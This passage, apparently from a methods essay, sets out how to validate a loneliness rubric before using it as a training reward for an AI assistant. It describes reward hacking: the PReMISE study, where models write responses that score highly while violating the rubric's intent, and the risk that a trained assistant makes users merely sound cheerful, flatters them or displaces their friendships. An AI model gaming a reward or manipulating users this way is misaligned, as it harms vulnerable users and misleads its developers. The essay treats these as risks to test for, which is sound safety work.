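With r = 0.8 and c = 0.6, the reliability of the difference is only 0.5. Lin notes that a measure's correlation with anything else can't be expected to exceed the square root of its reliability, which here is 0.71. Raising r to 0.9 brings the reliability of the difference to 0.75, so 0.9 is a better target for r than the 0.8 that researchers usually call good.

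The coders need checking next. Kim and colleagues report that GPT-5 matched a student's labels on 76 per cent of marks for 29 posts by caregivers and 80 per cent for 31 posts by other people. These samples can't support much, because the nursing professors had used the same 29 posts to design the rubric and the researchers had chosen both samples for their high loneliness scores. With only 31 posts, an accuracy of 68 per cent on one rubric line has a 95 per cent interval from about 50 to 81 per cent.

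GPT-5 was least accurate on "no", at 63 and 47 per cent. This hardly matters for finding lonely people on Reddit, but it is serious for the company, because users who have become less lonely should produce "no" marks. The company should collect about 200 answers that coders marked "no", enough to estimate an accuracy of 85 per cent to within 5 points. Some of the coders should see only the definition of loneliness, not the rubric.

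The 700 users in the next step complete the UCLA scale and a depression questionnaire twice, four weeks apart. *Predictors of Loneliness in Older Adults Using Multimodal Analysis of Speech and Language* (Khandode, Kosuri and colleagues, 2026) gives a realistic benchmark. Its predictions, based on telephone interviews with 310 older adults, correlated with self-reported loneliness at 0.28 from the words alone and 0.30 with tone of voice added. The study used word counts and topic models, so a language model that can't reach 0.30 is probably not worth using. A correlation of 0.30 accounts for only 9 per cent of the variance, which is too little to tell whether one user is lonely. It can be enough to compare averages across thousands of users, provided the errors don't favour one version of the assistant.

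Because the reward depends on change, changes in the score should also correlate with changes on the scale. A minimum correlation of 0.20 seems fair, given that Ringwald and colleagues' diary scores tracked people's better and worse days at 0.28. The score should also distinguish loneliness from depression. If it correlates at 0.35 with the loneliness scale and 0.25 with the depression questionnaire, and those two measures correlate at 0.5 with each other, a test with 700 users has an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference between 0.35 and 0.25.

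For the known-groups test, the company could compare people who lost a partner in the past year with people of the same age who have lived alone contentedly for years. Both groups live alone, so a judge that scores solitude as loneliness will fail. An editor should first remove any mention of the death, and the company should use the UCLA scale to confirm that the groups differ in loneliness. With a hundred people in each group, the test has an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of 0.4 standard deviations.

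The company also has to check whether the score works equally well for different users. Khandode and colleagues' text predictions correlated at only 0.17 with loneliness among White participants. Among Black participants, no word category in their dictionary was significantly associated with greater loneliness, which they attribute to the dictionary's poor coverage of how different cultures express emotion. A judge may have similar gaps. If users with equal questionnaire scores differ by more than about 0.2 standard deviations on the rubric because of their ethnicity, age or dialect, the reward will favour assistants that suit some groups.

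### Testing the effect by hand, then after training

Jia and colleagues advise platforms to test hand-labelled feeds on real users before they automate anything. The company can follow this advice with two versions of its existing assistant, only one of which is instructed to encourage users to contact people they know. The company randomly assigns 1,400 users to the two versions. Coders score the answers at the start and after four weeks, without knowing which version each user had. Scoring takes about 230 hours at five minutes an answer. The trial doesn't need a judge, so it can start as soon as the experts have agreed on the lines.

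If the coders' scores favour one version and the UCLA scale favours the other, the company should stop, because even a judge that copied the coders perfectly would train the assistant in the wrong direction. If both favour the same version, the judge can rescore the same answers, so automating the rubric needs no new participants at this stage.

With 700 users per group, a study has an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of 0.15 standard deviations. Developers should calculate the sample size they need rather than copy a published figure. For example, Jia and colleagues state that 432 people would be enough to detect a small effect (f = 0.10) among three feeds, but the standard formula for comparing three groups gives about 970.

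The trial should also record how much time users spend with other people. *Living with AI Companions* (2026), which surveyed chatbot users twice, found that sustained companionship with an AI predicted less contact with humans and, through that, lower well-being. Other differences between users could explain this correlation, but the project could obviously do harm if the assistant replaced users' friends. The same study averaged loneliness with five other aspects of well-being into one reliable score (alpha of 0.88 and 0.89). The company should report loneliness separately, since the average can improve while loneliness gets worse.

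Before training, it is worth testing whether a response can score highly on the rubric while violating its intent. Roy, Pujari and colleagues (2026), in *PReMISE*, had one model write such responses for individual rubric lines and a second model check whether they succeeded. For their own rubrics, 46.4 per cent of attempts succeeded. Rewriting the lines cut this to 36.0 per cent, with almost no loss of agreement between judges. Human annotators confirmed only 72.7 per cent of the exploits that the second model flagged. For the loneliness rubric, the first model would write answers that any reader would find lonely but that the judge would score as contented.

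Users still write the texts after training, but the assistant may have taught them to sound cheerful. The company therefore has to repeat the comparisons with coders and both questionnaires for 700 new users of the trained assistant.

A final trial compares the trained assistant with the ordinary one and with one the company has trained only to make users' answers sound more cheerful. The third group has the same purpose as the anger filter proposed for feeds. Suppose training improves the rubric score by 0.5 standard deviations of change. If changes in the score and in the scale still correlate at 0.20, loneliness should fall by about 0.20 × 0.5 = 0.10 standard deviations. Detecting that takes about 1,600 people per group. A fall close to zero would mean that training had mostly improved something other than loneliness.

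### What the published frameworks leave out

Several published frameworks cover parts of this procedure, but none covers all of it.

| Framework | Made for | What it requires | What it omits for a converted rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lin (dual validity) | Psychological research with language models | Evidence that grows with the strength of the claim | Use of the score as a reward |
| *A validity-guided workflow* | The same research, in six stages | For text coding: tests on held-out texts and robustness to rewording | Structure and response processes |
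| Simons and colleagues | Scoring texts with reworded scale items | Several prompts per construct, consistency, outside correlations | Effects on users, training |
| Kearns | Benchmarks of model ability | Factors that are separate from model size | Content, judges, effects on users |
| Aich and colleagues | The text of a rubric | Relevance, coverage and sensible weights | The scores a judge gives |
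| Roy and colleagues | A rubric together with its judge | Clear lines, reliability, fit with human preferences, resistance to attack | Self-report, effects on users, training |

The workflow's omission could do the most damage because it is easy to miss. Lin's dual-validity review and workflow both sort studies by the role of the model. Where a model is only a research tool, the workflow's table marks internal structure and response processes as "not applicable". A company that regards its judge as a text coder could therefore follow the workflow and still skip two of the steps above. But a rubric that keeps the name "loneliness" should meet the review's stricter requirements for psychological instruments, however the company classifies its judge.

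Aich and colleagues offer the best tools for examining a rubric before anyone uses it. They deliberately damaged good rubrics in known ways, for instance by duplicating lines or making them easy to game. A simple classifier using their quality measures identified the type of damage 75.0 per cent of the time, compared with 56.7 per cent for Claude Opus 4.8 when it was shown the rubric and asked directly. The comparison favours the classifier, which had labelled examples to learn from and could compare each damaged rubric with its undamaged original, which a developer with a new rubric would not have. One of their measures can also be misleading, since merging several lines into one raised the rubric's average relevance but made the rubric worse.

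Roy and colleagues come closest to testing what a reward depends on, since they examine the judge's scores and try to exploit them. They compared rubrics from six methods, and none was best on every test. High agreement between judges didn't mean a rubric was hard to fool. But they check the rubrics against which of two responses people prefer, and a lonely user may well prefer an assistant that flatters them and keeps them talking. They exclude rubrics for goals that should override preferences, so a loneliness reward may fall outside their framework.

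Both teams leave the effects of training to later work. Aich and colleagues propose training models on sound and deliberately damaged rubrics and comparing the results. This would show which faults a model exploits and which are harmless, so a developer could decide which of these checks deserve the most money.
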